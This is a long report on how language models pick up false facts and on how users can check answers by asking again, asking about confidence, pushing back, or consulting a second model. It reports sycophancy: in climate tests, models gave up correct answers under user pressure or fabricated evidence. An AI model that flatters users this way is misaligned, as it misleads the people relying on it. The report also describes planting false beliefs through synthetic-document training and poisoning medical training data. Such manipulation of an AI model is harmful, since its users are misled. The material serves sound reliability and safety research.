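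Asking for criticism worked better on egregious facts. The gravity model used the false law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In some cases, a model found more errors in its own answer when the researchers attributed it to another model. Results like these make it hard to say what a model believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check.

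In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the planted fact over four turns. The trained models mostly kept to their answers, except on some egregiously false facts, and often used details from the planted documents to try to persuade their opponent. When the opponent asked how such a narrow vote could have changed Kansas law so quickly, the trained model cited high turnout in conservative rural counties and a campaign that promised "reasonable restrictions". The model with the story in its prompt eventually conceded that its account was "problematic", but didn't say that the amendment had failed.

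The opponent in this debate attacked the plausibility of the Kansas story without giving the real result, which made the challenge weaker. In a separate test, the researchers confronted models with true facts that contradicted their planted beliefs. The models still kept those beliefs, and often reconciled them with the facts through vague remarks about the need for a "nuanced understanding". A detailed contrary account presented as a search result had much more effect than argument.

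Longer reasoning did not help much either. For this test the researchers used Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They planted six facts, two from every grade except the one for events after the training data ends. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens, and each time asked the model to examine its knowledge critically. None consistently reduced the rate of false answers. A model switched between the true and false answers partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts but away from it on more plausible ones. On the cake question, the model noted that 350°F was common advice and then settled on 450°F.

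Slocum and colleagues suggest that training models to reason may not encourage them to question firmly held beliefs. The model only repeated itself beyond 1,200 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how newer models would do if they can reason usefully for much longer. Larger models believed the planted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones in three families of open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

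The trained models might also have been pretending that the false facts were true. To test this, the researchers told a model that had not been trained on those facts to pretend they were true, then put both kinds of model in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The model told to pretend dropped the falsehood much more often than the trained models, at least for subtle facts and for events before the end of the training data. This is good evidence that the trained models were doing more than pretending.

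### What the model's internal activity shows

Researchers can also look for a planted belief with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they produce inside the model. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 ordinary statements and then applied it to the planted facts. It tended to classify the planted version as true and the correct version as false, except for the most egregious planted facts.

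However, the probe gave similar results for false facts that appeared only in the system prompt, and models tended to abandon those facts when challenged. A model will therefore not necessarily defend a statement that the probe classifies as true.

A stricter probe separated most planted falsehoods from real knowledge. The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 true facts they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It detected none of the false events dated after the training data ended, and it missed three of the five dated before.

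Even where the probe succeeded, it may have detected a difference in wording rather than whether the model represented the fact as false. The planted documents described their claims as surprising or unexpected far more often than web text does. At least for plausible errors, these experiments give no reason to expect that a developer could find a learned falsehood by searching the model for signs that it represents the claim as false.

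### False facts in the prompt

A system prompt can make a model use a false fact without changing what the model has learned. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to create one model that would treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge, so that safety researchers would not need to train a new model for each false fact.

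The researchers counted an answer as showing belief in a false fact only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time on simple questions. It often went along with the false fact but almost always mentioned its source. The researchers then trained it on documents about many other false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact in the prompt. On facts it had not seen in training, the model met the standard 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

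These beliefs were still weaker than ones planted by training on documents about a single fact. In one test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the false fact. The model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept asserting the fact more often than the original model did, but less often than models trained on that fact. Results also varied between models. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the false fact about 90% of the time after similar training, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

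Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose further, but this is hard to interpret because the reward closely matched the measure of belief. The model may simply have learned not to mention the prompt.

They also decoded words from a model's internal activity while it was answering, and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". Many of these terms appeared in the original model when its prompt contained a false fact. Few appeared in a model trained on documents about that fact, although they still appeared for other false facts. This fits the results of the standard probe and makes it less likely that the trained models were repeating a claim they still represented as false.

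When a model takes a false statement from its prompt, it will often attribute the statement to the prompt, which gives the user something to check. If it learned the error in training, it usually has no such source to cite and may invent one.

### What makes a falsehood take hold

Whether a model learned a false claim depended on the amount of text and on how believable the claim was initially. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The false answers typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and further documents helped most with the egregious facts. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted success well, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

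For the more plausible facts, the researchers could train repeatedly on far fewer different documents without weakening the model's belief. But for one egregious fact, about a supposed custom among programmers, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 for the same amount of training lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

Agreement between the documents had a large effect, as it did with the consistent false rules in Krestnikov's small models. Slocum and colleagues began with poor documents, some of which contradicted the planted story or supported it only vaguely. Making the documents more consistent and direct strengthened the model's belief substantially, but making them look more realistic had little effect.

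The documents' apparent authority also mattered little. Models learned the false facts about equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Li and colleagues did find that a model favoured details from newspaper-style text, but they made two versions of each biography compete. The planted documents all supported the same version, so such cues were less useful to the model.

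Most surprisingly, the models learned the subtle falsehoods and the false events almost as well when the documents were labelled as false. The researchers put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something untrue. In another version, they also listed which parts were wrong. The notices weakened only the effect of the egregious falsehoods. When asked directly about such a document, a model could identify it as untrustworthy, but it still learned the content.

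Framing the text as pretense did prevent this. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true, then removed the instruction before testing. The model no longer gave the false answers. The researchers suggest it had learned the material as part of a role, separate from the way it normally answers questions.

### How far this applies to natural errors

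The bridge's misprinted opening date resembles the more plausible planted facts, since nothing in general knowledge rules it out. Planting a false fact might even be harder than teaching a model the misprint, because many of the planted facts had to displace a true answer the model had already learned. If so, a model that has learned the misprint should be just as hard to talk out of it as a model trained on a planted fact.

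But the experiments differ from ordinary training in ways that probably make planted beliefs stronger. The planted documents all support the same story, whereas the web often contains both a misconception and its correction. A model trained on many pages debunking the myth about cracking knuckles may produce the correction when asked to criticise the claim, much as the gravity model identified its false law. The planted documents also supply arguments the model can use in a debate. A misprinted year comes with no supporting arguments, though a model might still make some up.

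Planted facts also differ from natural errors in when they enter training and how concentrated they are. Slocum and colleagues planted the facts after all other training had finished, and the planted documents made up half of the final mix. Natural errors are scattered through a much larger corpus, and the developer's later post-training may remove some of them. The concentrated training also has side effects that a natural error is unlikely to have. Even with ordinary web pages mixed in, models mentioned the planted topic somewhat more often than the original model did. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact also became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

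An experiment with medical text came closer to natural conditions by placing false statements in the main training corpus. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, with medical misinformation. Changing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, made the resulting models more likely to produce harmful medical errors. The rest of the corpus was unchanged, so the models also trained on whatever accurate medical writing it contained.

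As with the bridge, the share of false text on the particular subject probably matters more than its share of the whole corpus, so that figure does not show that one false page in 100,000 would teach a model any given error. The study measured how often the models made medical errors, not whether they defended them when challenged. It therefore supports the claim that false text in an ordinary corpus causes false answers, but the evidence that models argue for such answers comes mainly from facts planted late in training.

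The altered models scored as well as unaltered ones on the benchmarks researchers commonly use to test medical language models. A benchmark can reveal a learned error only if it includes questions about the subject of that error, so a good overall score is weak evidence that any particular answer is correct.

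## Asking the same model again: repetition, confidence and challenge

A user who doubts an answer can test it within the chat by asking the question again, asking how sure the model is, or disagreeing. All three checks rely on the same training as the original answer, so if the model mistakenly learned that the bridge opened in 1931, they may not reveal the error.

### How semantic entropy works

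Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues use to find confabulations, measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sets out the procedure in three steps. The software first draws several answers, five in this case, at a temperature high enough for them to vary. It then groups them with the help of a smaller language model that judges whether one sentence implies another. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1931" and "It opened in 1931" form one group. Finally, it calculates

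SE = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of the answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

If the model gives ten different years in ten attempts at the bridge question, each group has a share of 0.1 and the entropy is 3.32 bits. If all ten answers are 1931, the single group has a share of 1 and the entropy is zero. Seven answers of 1931 and three of 1913 give 0.88 bits. A detector might flag that last case, even though the model learned the false year from its training text.

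*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives a real example. A very small model, with half a billion parameters, answered a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which give an entropy of 1.92 bits. Because this exceeded the threshold of 1.34, the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

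Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can divide its probability between different answers or between different ways of writing the same one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives the example of "St" and "Saint", which a detector that compared exact words would count as a disagreement. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the paper found that in 16% to 47% of wrong outputs, the right concept had at least 20% of the probability when the model settled on an answer. If the whole answer kept a 20% probability, someone who asked ten times would have an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. Repetition is therefore worth trying, although it would not show which answer was right.

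A person can do a rough version of this by asking the same question several times and comparing the replies. Each attempt needs a new chat, because a long conversation can cause errors. *RAG in clinical practice* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gave a retrieval-based medical system the same query 100 times. The system hallucinated in 5% of runs with no earlier conversation and in 40% after ten earlier exchanges.

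### Errors that survive repetition

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy and three other kinds of detector on self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that keep the same meaning across all fifteen samples of a model's answer. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). For each model, they built one test set from self-consistent errors and another from errors that varied. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers, and the same number of right answers for comparison.

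They scored the detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, errors that varied | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings across ten answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
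| Answer probability | The probability the model gave to its own words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| "Is this true?" prompt | The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | Activity inside the model, with labelled examples from the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the first three methods on errors that varied between samples and mostly the worst on errors that did not. The poor result is partly due to how Tan and colleagues defined the unvarying errors. They selected errors that had shown no variation in fifteen samples, then looked for variation in ten samples at the same temperature, so nearly all of those errors must have had entropy close to zero. Right answers sometimes vary, which can make them look more doubtful than the errors and push the method's score below 0.5.

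Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller models, or slightly more. Repeating a question therefore misses a greater share of the errors that larger models make. Errors learned from training data would produce this pattern, since a larger model learns more facts but also remembers false statements. But Tan and colleagues did not trace any of the errors to training text, so other explanations are possible.

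*The Confidence Manifold* comes closer to testing learned errors because it used TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Lin and colleagues built around common misconceptions. Semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was slightly higher on average for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), but the two ranges overlapped too much for the difference to be useful, and the AUROC was only 0.58. This test did not select errors for their consistency, so the way errors were defined cannot explain the poor result.

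### Why guesses can also repeat

A wrong answer that keeps coming back may not show whether the model learned the error or guessed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that it does in *The Alignment Paradox*. They put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their post-trained versions. They counted a wrong answer as confident if the model gave the words in that answer an average probability of at least 95%.

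The base models rarely made confident errors, between 38 and 104 times each. The post-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. The chat format explains some of the increase, but when the researchers tested three of the pairs without it, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

Huang and colleagues then asked each of these questions ten more times at temperature 0.7. The post-trained models repeated the same wrong name in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models, but only 0.51 in the post-trained ones.

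The researchers describe the repeated answers as fabricated, and the base models' uncertainty supports this. If a base model had firmly learned a false statement from its training text, it should already have answered confidently before post-training. But the researchers did not search the training text, and post-training could make a model confident in a half-learned error just as it could with a guess. Suppose the base model gives 1931 a probability of 70%, because 70% of the passages about the bridge contain the misprint. Post-training could raise that to 99%, and a user of the chatbot would then see 1931 almost every time. A chatbot may therefore repeat a learned error more reliably than its frequency in the training text would predict, and may also repeat some answers that never appeared in that text.

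Reasoning before answering can make errors repeat more too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and left everything else unchanged. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. With n wrong answers to a question, of which n_a give the particular answer a, that probability is

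C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / n(n − 1)

With reasoning, the rate at which two wrong answers matched rose in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. On one set of science questions, for instance, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% of the time with it.

Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user who turns reasoning on should expect fewer errors, but asking again is less likely to expose those that remain. Althoubi's questions came from mathematics and multiple-choice tests, which take more working out than recalling the date of a bridge, so the size of the effect on plain factual questions is uncertain.

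### How much agreement is worth

How much a user learns from a repeated answer depends on how often the model is right overall. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each person asked every assigned question 50 times. The science questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level problems with four options each.

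On 77% of these questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. Those answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% on all the questions, so a repeated answer was only slightly more likely to be right. Repetition was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose accuracy was 64% when at least 80% of its attempts matched, compared with 52% overall.

Some of this agreement came from the format of the questions. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56% of 48 sampled questions, and both models tended to avoid whichever option was labelled D. The official answer key also seems to be wrong on a few questions. But the students wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked. Rewording the prompt therefore often failed to expose the error.

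GPQA questions require reasoning as well as facts, and a model that repeatedly gets one wrong may be making the same faulty deduction each time. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, from April 2025. Ding ran a smaller test on newer Anthropic models, asking each of 48 questions ten times. When Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 36% of cases, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reliability of repeated answers therefore varies a good deal between models, even those from the same company.

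Other tests on 2026 models also found confident repetition, though none isolated errors learned from training text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked models to apply written eligibility rules with three levels of exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected a 59-year-old veteran on all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. Opus 4.6's accuracy on that set of rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name. If an answer changes from one month to the next, the cause may therefore be an update to the service.

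*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash in November on 456 questions that depended on a definition the model did not have. Disagreement across ten samples separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. These errors came from a missing definition rather than a false statement in the training data, so the result mainly shows that newer models can also repeat a wrong answer for reasons other than a learned error.

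Users can also ask again in another language, but a changed answer is then harder to interpret. In tests by UNESCO and University College London, models averaged 88.6% correct on climate questions in English and 78.3% in Swahili, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). A different answer in a language with less online text may therefore well be the wrong one. An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that it is correct, because Slocum and colleagues' models repeated planted falsehoods in languages that the planted documents had not used.

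### Asking how sure the model is

A user can ask a model to rate its confidence, or paste an answer back and ask whether it is true. Tan and colleagues tested a version of the second method. They gave the model the question and its own answer, asked it to choose "True" or "False", and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". This detected self-consistent errors better than semantic entropy in seven of the eight comparisons, but its AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.75. A chat user would do worse, because most chatbots show only the chosen word, and the reply is "True" whether the probability of that word was 60% or 99%.

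Ding compared several such signals on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation with being right was 0.31 for agreement between samples, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the true-or-false prompt. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model usually failed to state its confidence in the requested form. When it succeeded, its stated confidence averaged 92%, although it got most of the problems wrong.

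In the November test of DeepSeek V4 Flash, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.62, the same as repeated answers. That is better than chance, but it means that when a random wrong answer is paired with a random right one, the wrong answer has the lower confidence only about 62% of the time.

These ratings could help with a learned error only if the model contained some information indicating that the statement was false. Tan and colleagues' probe detected such information. It scored at least 0.75 on self-consistent errors when trained on examples from the same set of questions, and at least 0.69 when trained on examples from the other set. The models' own verdicts reflected this information poorly, and users of a commercial chatbot cannot run a probe to get it.

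Signals based on the model's probabilities have further weaknesses. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a low-entropy answer may be a confident fact, a confident invention or a learned "I don't know". On questions about citations, lower-entropy answers were more likely to be wrong, and the paper concludes that checking a reference requires looking it up. In one Qwen3 model, Althoubi found that higher-probability answers were more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

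### Disagreeing with the model

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained mostly defended plausible planted falsehoods against warnings and arguments. In other experiments, by contrast, models gave up correct answers. For the UNESCO and University College London report, presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, researchers challenged fifteen models on questions the models had answered correctly. The researchers began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, and finally offered made-up evidence. Global Issues reports that every model gave way on some questions and that, of the answers that changed, about eight in ten changed at the first disagreement.

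*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reported that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Some models even agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Their training text must have contradicted that claim many times, so a model can give up a fact even when its training text supports it well. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, said in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) that a model "will be pushed to align with the users' preference". Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

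Repetition alone can have the same effect. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes how Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona put 100 false statements to seven older models up to 50 times within one conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but affirmed 18 of them by the fiftieth repetition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed a falsehood in only 0.08% of its replies. When the researchers used escalating arguments instead, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its replies, though some replies were hard to classify because they were sarcastic.

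Rodriguez and colleagues also presented the models' false answers again in a new conversation. Four of the models corrected every one, although the numbers were small. An error that a user has talked a model into should tend to disappear in a new chat, while an error learned in training should come back.

Pressure can also make a model more emphatic. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) exposed models to five turns of increasingly conspiratorial climate scepticism. A Qwen model's support for the science weakened, while a Mistral model became more assertive, although a single sceptical message had not affected it. A user might mistake the Mistral model's growing firmness for a sign of good evidence, when it was a response to the tone of the conversation.

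### Why neither response shows who is right

A model's reaction to a challenge is informative only if it reacts differently when it is right and when it is wrong. The odds that an answer is right, once the model has held firm, are

odds before the challenge × P(holds firm | right) / P(holds firm | wrong)

Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and that when challenged it keeps 60% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. It keeps 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 80% of the answers it keeps are right, the same share as before the challenge. Now suppose that the 20 wrong answers are learned errors, and that the model keeps 90% of those. It keeps 48 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and changes 32 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Only about 73% of the answers it keeps are right, so an answer that survives a challenge is slightly less likely to be right than the model's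 answers were overall.

Those percentages are invented, and real ones cannot be worked out from these experiments. The UNESCO report gives results for right answers under challenge, and Slocum and colleagues give results for planted falsehoods, but the models and challenges were different. Huang and colleagues come closest to testing both right answers and errors on the same models. They tried five ways of catching confident errors without further training, including asking the model to review its answer in a second turn. When a method left at least 97% of the right answers intact, it removed at most about 8% of the confident errors, and repeated self-correction spoiled some right answers. For those models, asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to find a confident error and carries some risk of losing a correct answer.

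Developers want models not to give in just because a user disagrees. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, tells a model not to change its stance solely to agree with the user. Anthropic's constitution, a document the company uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to give honest opinions instead of telling people what they want to hear. The UNESCO results suggest that current models fall well short of these standards.

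A model that followed these rules perfectly would still defend a learned error against a user who simply disagreed. If training has made 1931 as probable as any true date, the model would repeat it with honest confidence and resist pressure to change it. The rules allow a model to change its answer when the user offers evidence, and a detailed contrary account did shift the answers of Slocum and colleagues' models more than argument did. But models also gave up correct answers under pressure that included fabricated evidence from the UNESCO researchers. A user who pastes in a page giving 1913 may get the model to agree, but that agreement is no more reliable than the page.

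## Asking a second model: how often models share an error

A user who doubts one chatbot's answer can ask another company's chatbot the same question. This often exposes an invented answer, because a second model that lacks the fact will probably invent something else. A learned error may survive the check, since developers train their models on much of the same public text. If both models learned from the travel guides that copied the bridge's misprinted date, both will answer 1931, and the user will mistake their agreement for confirmation.

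### What a second model can catch

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts as true. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated and positive if the models tend to accept the same false claims. The share of false claims that both accept is

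p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by coincidence. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims, so the weaker model rejects nine in ten of the false claims that the better model accepts. A correlation of ρ = 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points, so both accept about 2.5%, and the weaker model catches only about half of the better model's errors. The overlap cannot exceed 5%, the better model's error rate. It reaches that limit at a correlation of about 0.69, where the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better model accepts.

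Two models' errors can be only moderately correlated even when the second model exposes none of the errors that both learned from training data. For example, if two of the better model's five percentage points of error are falsehoods that both models learned from the same pages, and all their other errors are independent, the correlation is about 0.27. The second model then exposes 55% of the better model's errors, but none of the learned ones.

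### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured this overlap in 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They gave each model claims from five datasets, asked whether each claim was true, and recorded the probability of "Yes" without letting the model reason first. Many of the models answered "Yes" too readily, and pairs jointly accepted 30.2% of the false claims. When the researchers corrected for this by raising the probability required to count as a yes, the figure fell to 13.3%. Of that, 9.3 percentage points would be expected from the models' individual error rates even if their errors were uncorrelated, and the other 4.0 came from correlation.

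The risk of a shared error depended heavily on the kind of claim. On three datasets that test models on reading comprehension or judging film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. For short factual statements, such as which country a city is in, the figure was below 3%. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, pairs jointly accepted 21% of the false answers.

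The researchers also describe a check that needs no answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. They found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors this way, depending on the dataset. A user could similarly ask, in separate chats, whether the bridge opened in 1931 and whether it opened in 1913. But if both models have firmly learned the misprint, they will say yes to 1931 and no to 1913, and the user won't be able to tell this from agreement on the correct year.

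### How often wrong models give the same answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong answer. They used published results for 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. Two models picking wrong options at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

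Pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer to questions they both missed. The researchers' regression for HELM implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match on about 74% of such questions. A Google model and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of them despite having no publicly stated connection, so models from different companies are not necessarily independent.

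Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models could agree on them more often than random choice would predict without having learned them from the same text. Ding used a stricter comparison on 46 GPQA science questions that accounted for each model's preference for certain option letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%, against 31% expected). GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of the 14 they both missed (71%, against 38%). GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12 (50%, against 27%), a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison did not account for options whose content is tempting. Some of the "errors" may also be faults in the answer key, since on one question all four models chose D and the official answer was B.

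In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure. They gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models without web access, and models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers attribute this to shared misconceptions but do not explain how they calculated the figure. If they took the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model missed would count as 100%, and two models picking wrong options at random would average 67%. The 87% would then be less striking than it looks beside Kim and colleagues' 60%.

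### Majority votes

Adding more models to a vote helps less if they tend to give the same wrong answers. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about 43 of the roughly 48 that the vote got wrong.

In the test by Manrique and colleagues, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten percentage points above their average of 74.6%. The researchers conclude that voting does not help, because the models fail together, but shared errors are not the only reason the vote lost to Gemini. It also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest. And the researchers used the answer key to identify the best model, which a user could not do. Someone who cannot tell which of several models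 is best on a subject may still do better with a vote than by picking one at random.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, explains that a vote can only select an answer that some model gave, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models put this share at only 2.3%, so measuring how often two models fail together overestimates how well a large panel can do. Chen found that combining models rarely beats the best single model on tasks with checkable answers. Gorbett and colleagues cite Guneet Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information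 as two independent votes.

### Whether a different developer helps

Asking a model from another developer may do little to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models using probes of their internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false claims that both probes accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With a second type of probe, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Correlation accounts for only about half of this overlap, so lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the overlap by about one percentage point. The overlap ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of the two models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

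Leaderboard results also show a modest effect. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, models from the same developer gave matching wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. *HalluScore* (2026) found a larger difference when it compared which questions models failed. The overlap was 69.8% for two Qwen models, but often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models. But GPT-5 failed on fewer questions, and two models that fail on the same question may give different wrong answers.

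The second model's ability seems to matter more than its origin. Tan and colleagues tried to detect self-consistent errors by having a second model read the first model's answer. They trained a probe on the second model's internal activity and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model:

combined score = (1 − λ) × score from first model + λ × score from second model

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by testing which value worked best. For answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to science questions, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a smaller Qwen model raised it to 0.836, and adding a smaller Llama model raised it to 0.845. Adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879, but that model's probe reached 0.874 on its own, so nearly all of the improvement came from using a stronger model. When the second model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the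 best weight was 1, which leaves out the first model.

The combined method raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 across four models and two question sets. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that more accurate probes, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, detected shared errors better than a detector trained specifically to find them. Chatbot users cannot run probes, but these results suggest that they could check a doubtful answer with a stronger model, preferably from another developer.

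### Why one study found little overlap

Tan and colleagues developed this method because they had found that models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% and 87% from the multiple-choice tests, because the studies counted different things.

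| Study | Form of answer | Cases counted | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues | One of four options | Models that missed a question | Same wrong option | 87% |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | One of four options | Questions that both models missed | Same wrong option | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | One of four options | Questions that at least one model missed | Same wrong option | About 24% |
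| Tan and colleagues | Free answer | Questions on which the first model repeated one wrong answer | The second model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample | 9.6% |

The two rows for HELM show how much the results depend on which questions the researchers counted. Counting only questions that both models missed leaves out every case in which the second model was right and asking it would have helped. Tan and colleagues included those cases. Their second model was also five times the size of the first, so it probably knew many of the answers the first lacked.

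The same two models could produce both kinds of result. As an invented example, suppose the first model repeats a wrong answer on 100 questions and the second model gets 30 of those wrong. If the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 18 of the 30, the models match 60% of the time when both are wrong. If it repeats that answer in every sample on only 10 of the 18, the overlap by Tan and colleagues' measure is 10%. So two models can share few of one model's errors and still often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

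Models that guess wrong are also more likely to agree on a multiple-choice question, because four options leave only three wrong answers. Without options, a date or name can be wrong in hundreds of ways, so unrelated guesses rarely match. Models still fail at least as often without options, however. When Chen asked the GPQA questions that way, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%, because the models no longer had a list from which to pick the right answer.

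The 9.6% figure is more relevant to the bridge question, which has no answer options, but it comes from a single pair of models tested in one direction. It also understates the risk for someone who asks the second model only once. A model that gave the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples would not count towards the 9.6%, yet that user would almost certainly see the wrong answer.

### Whether shared training text is the cause

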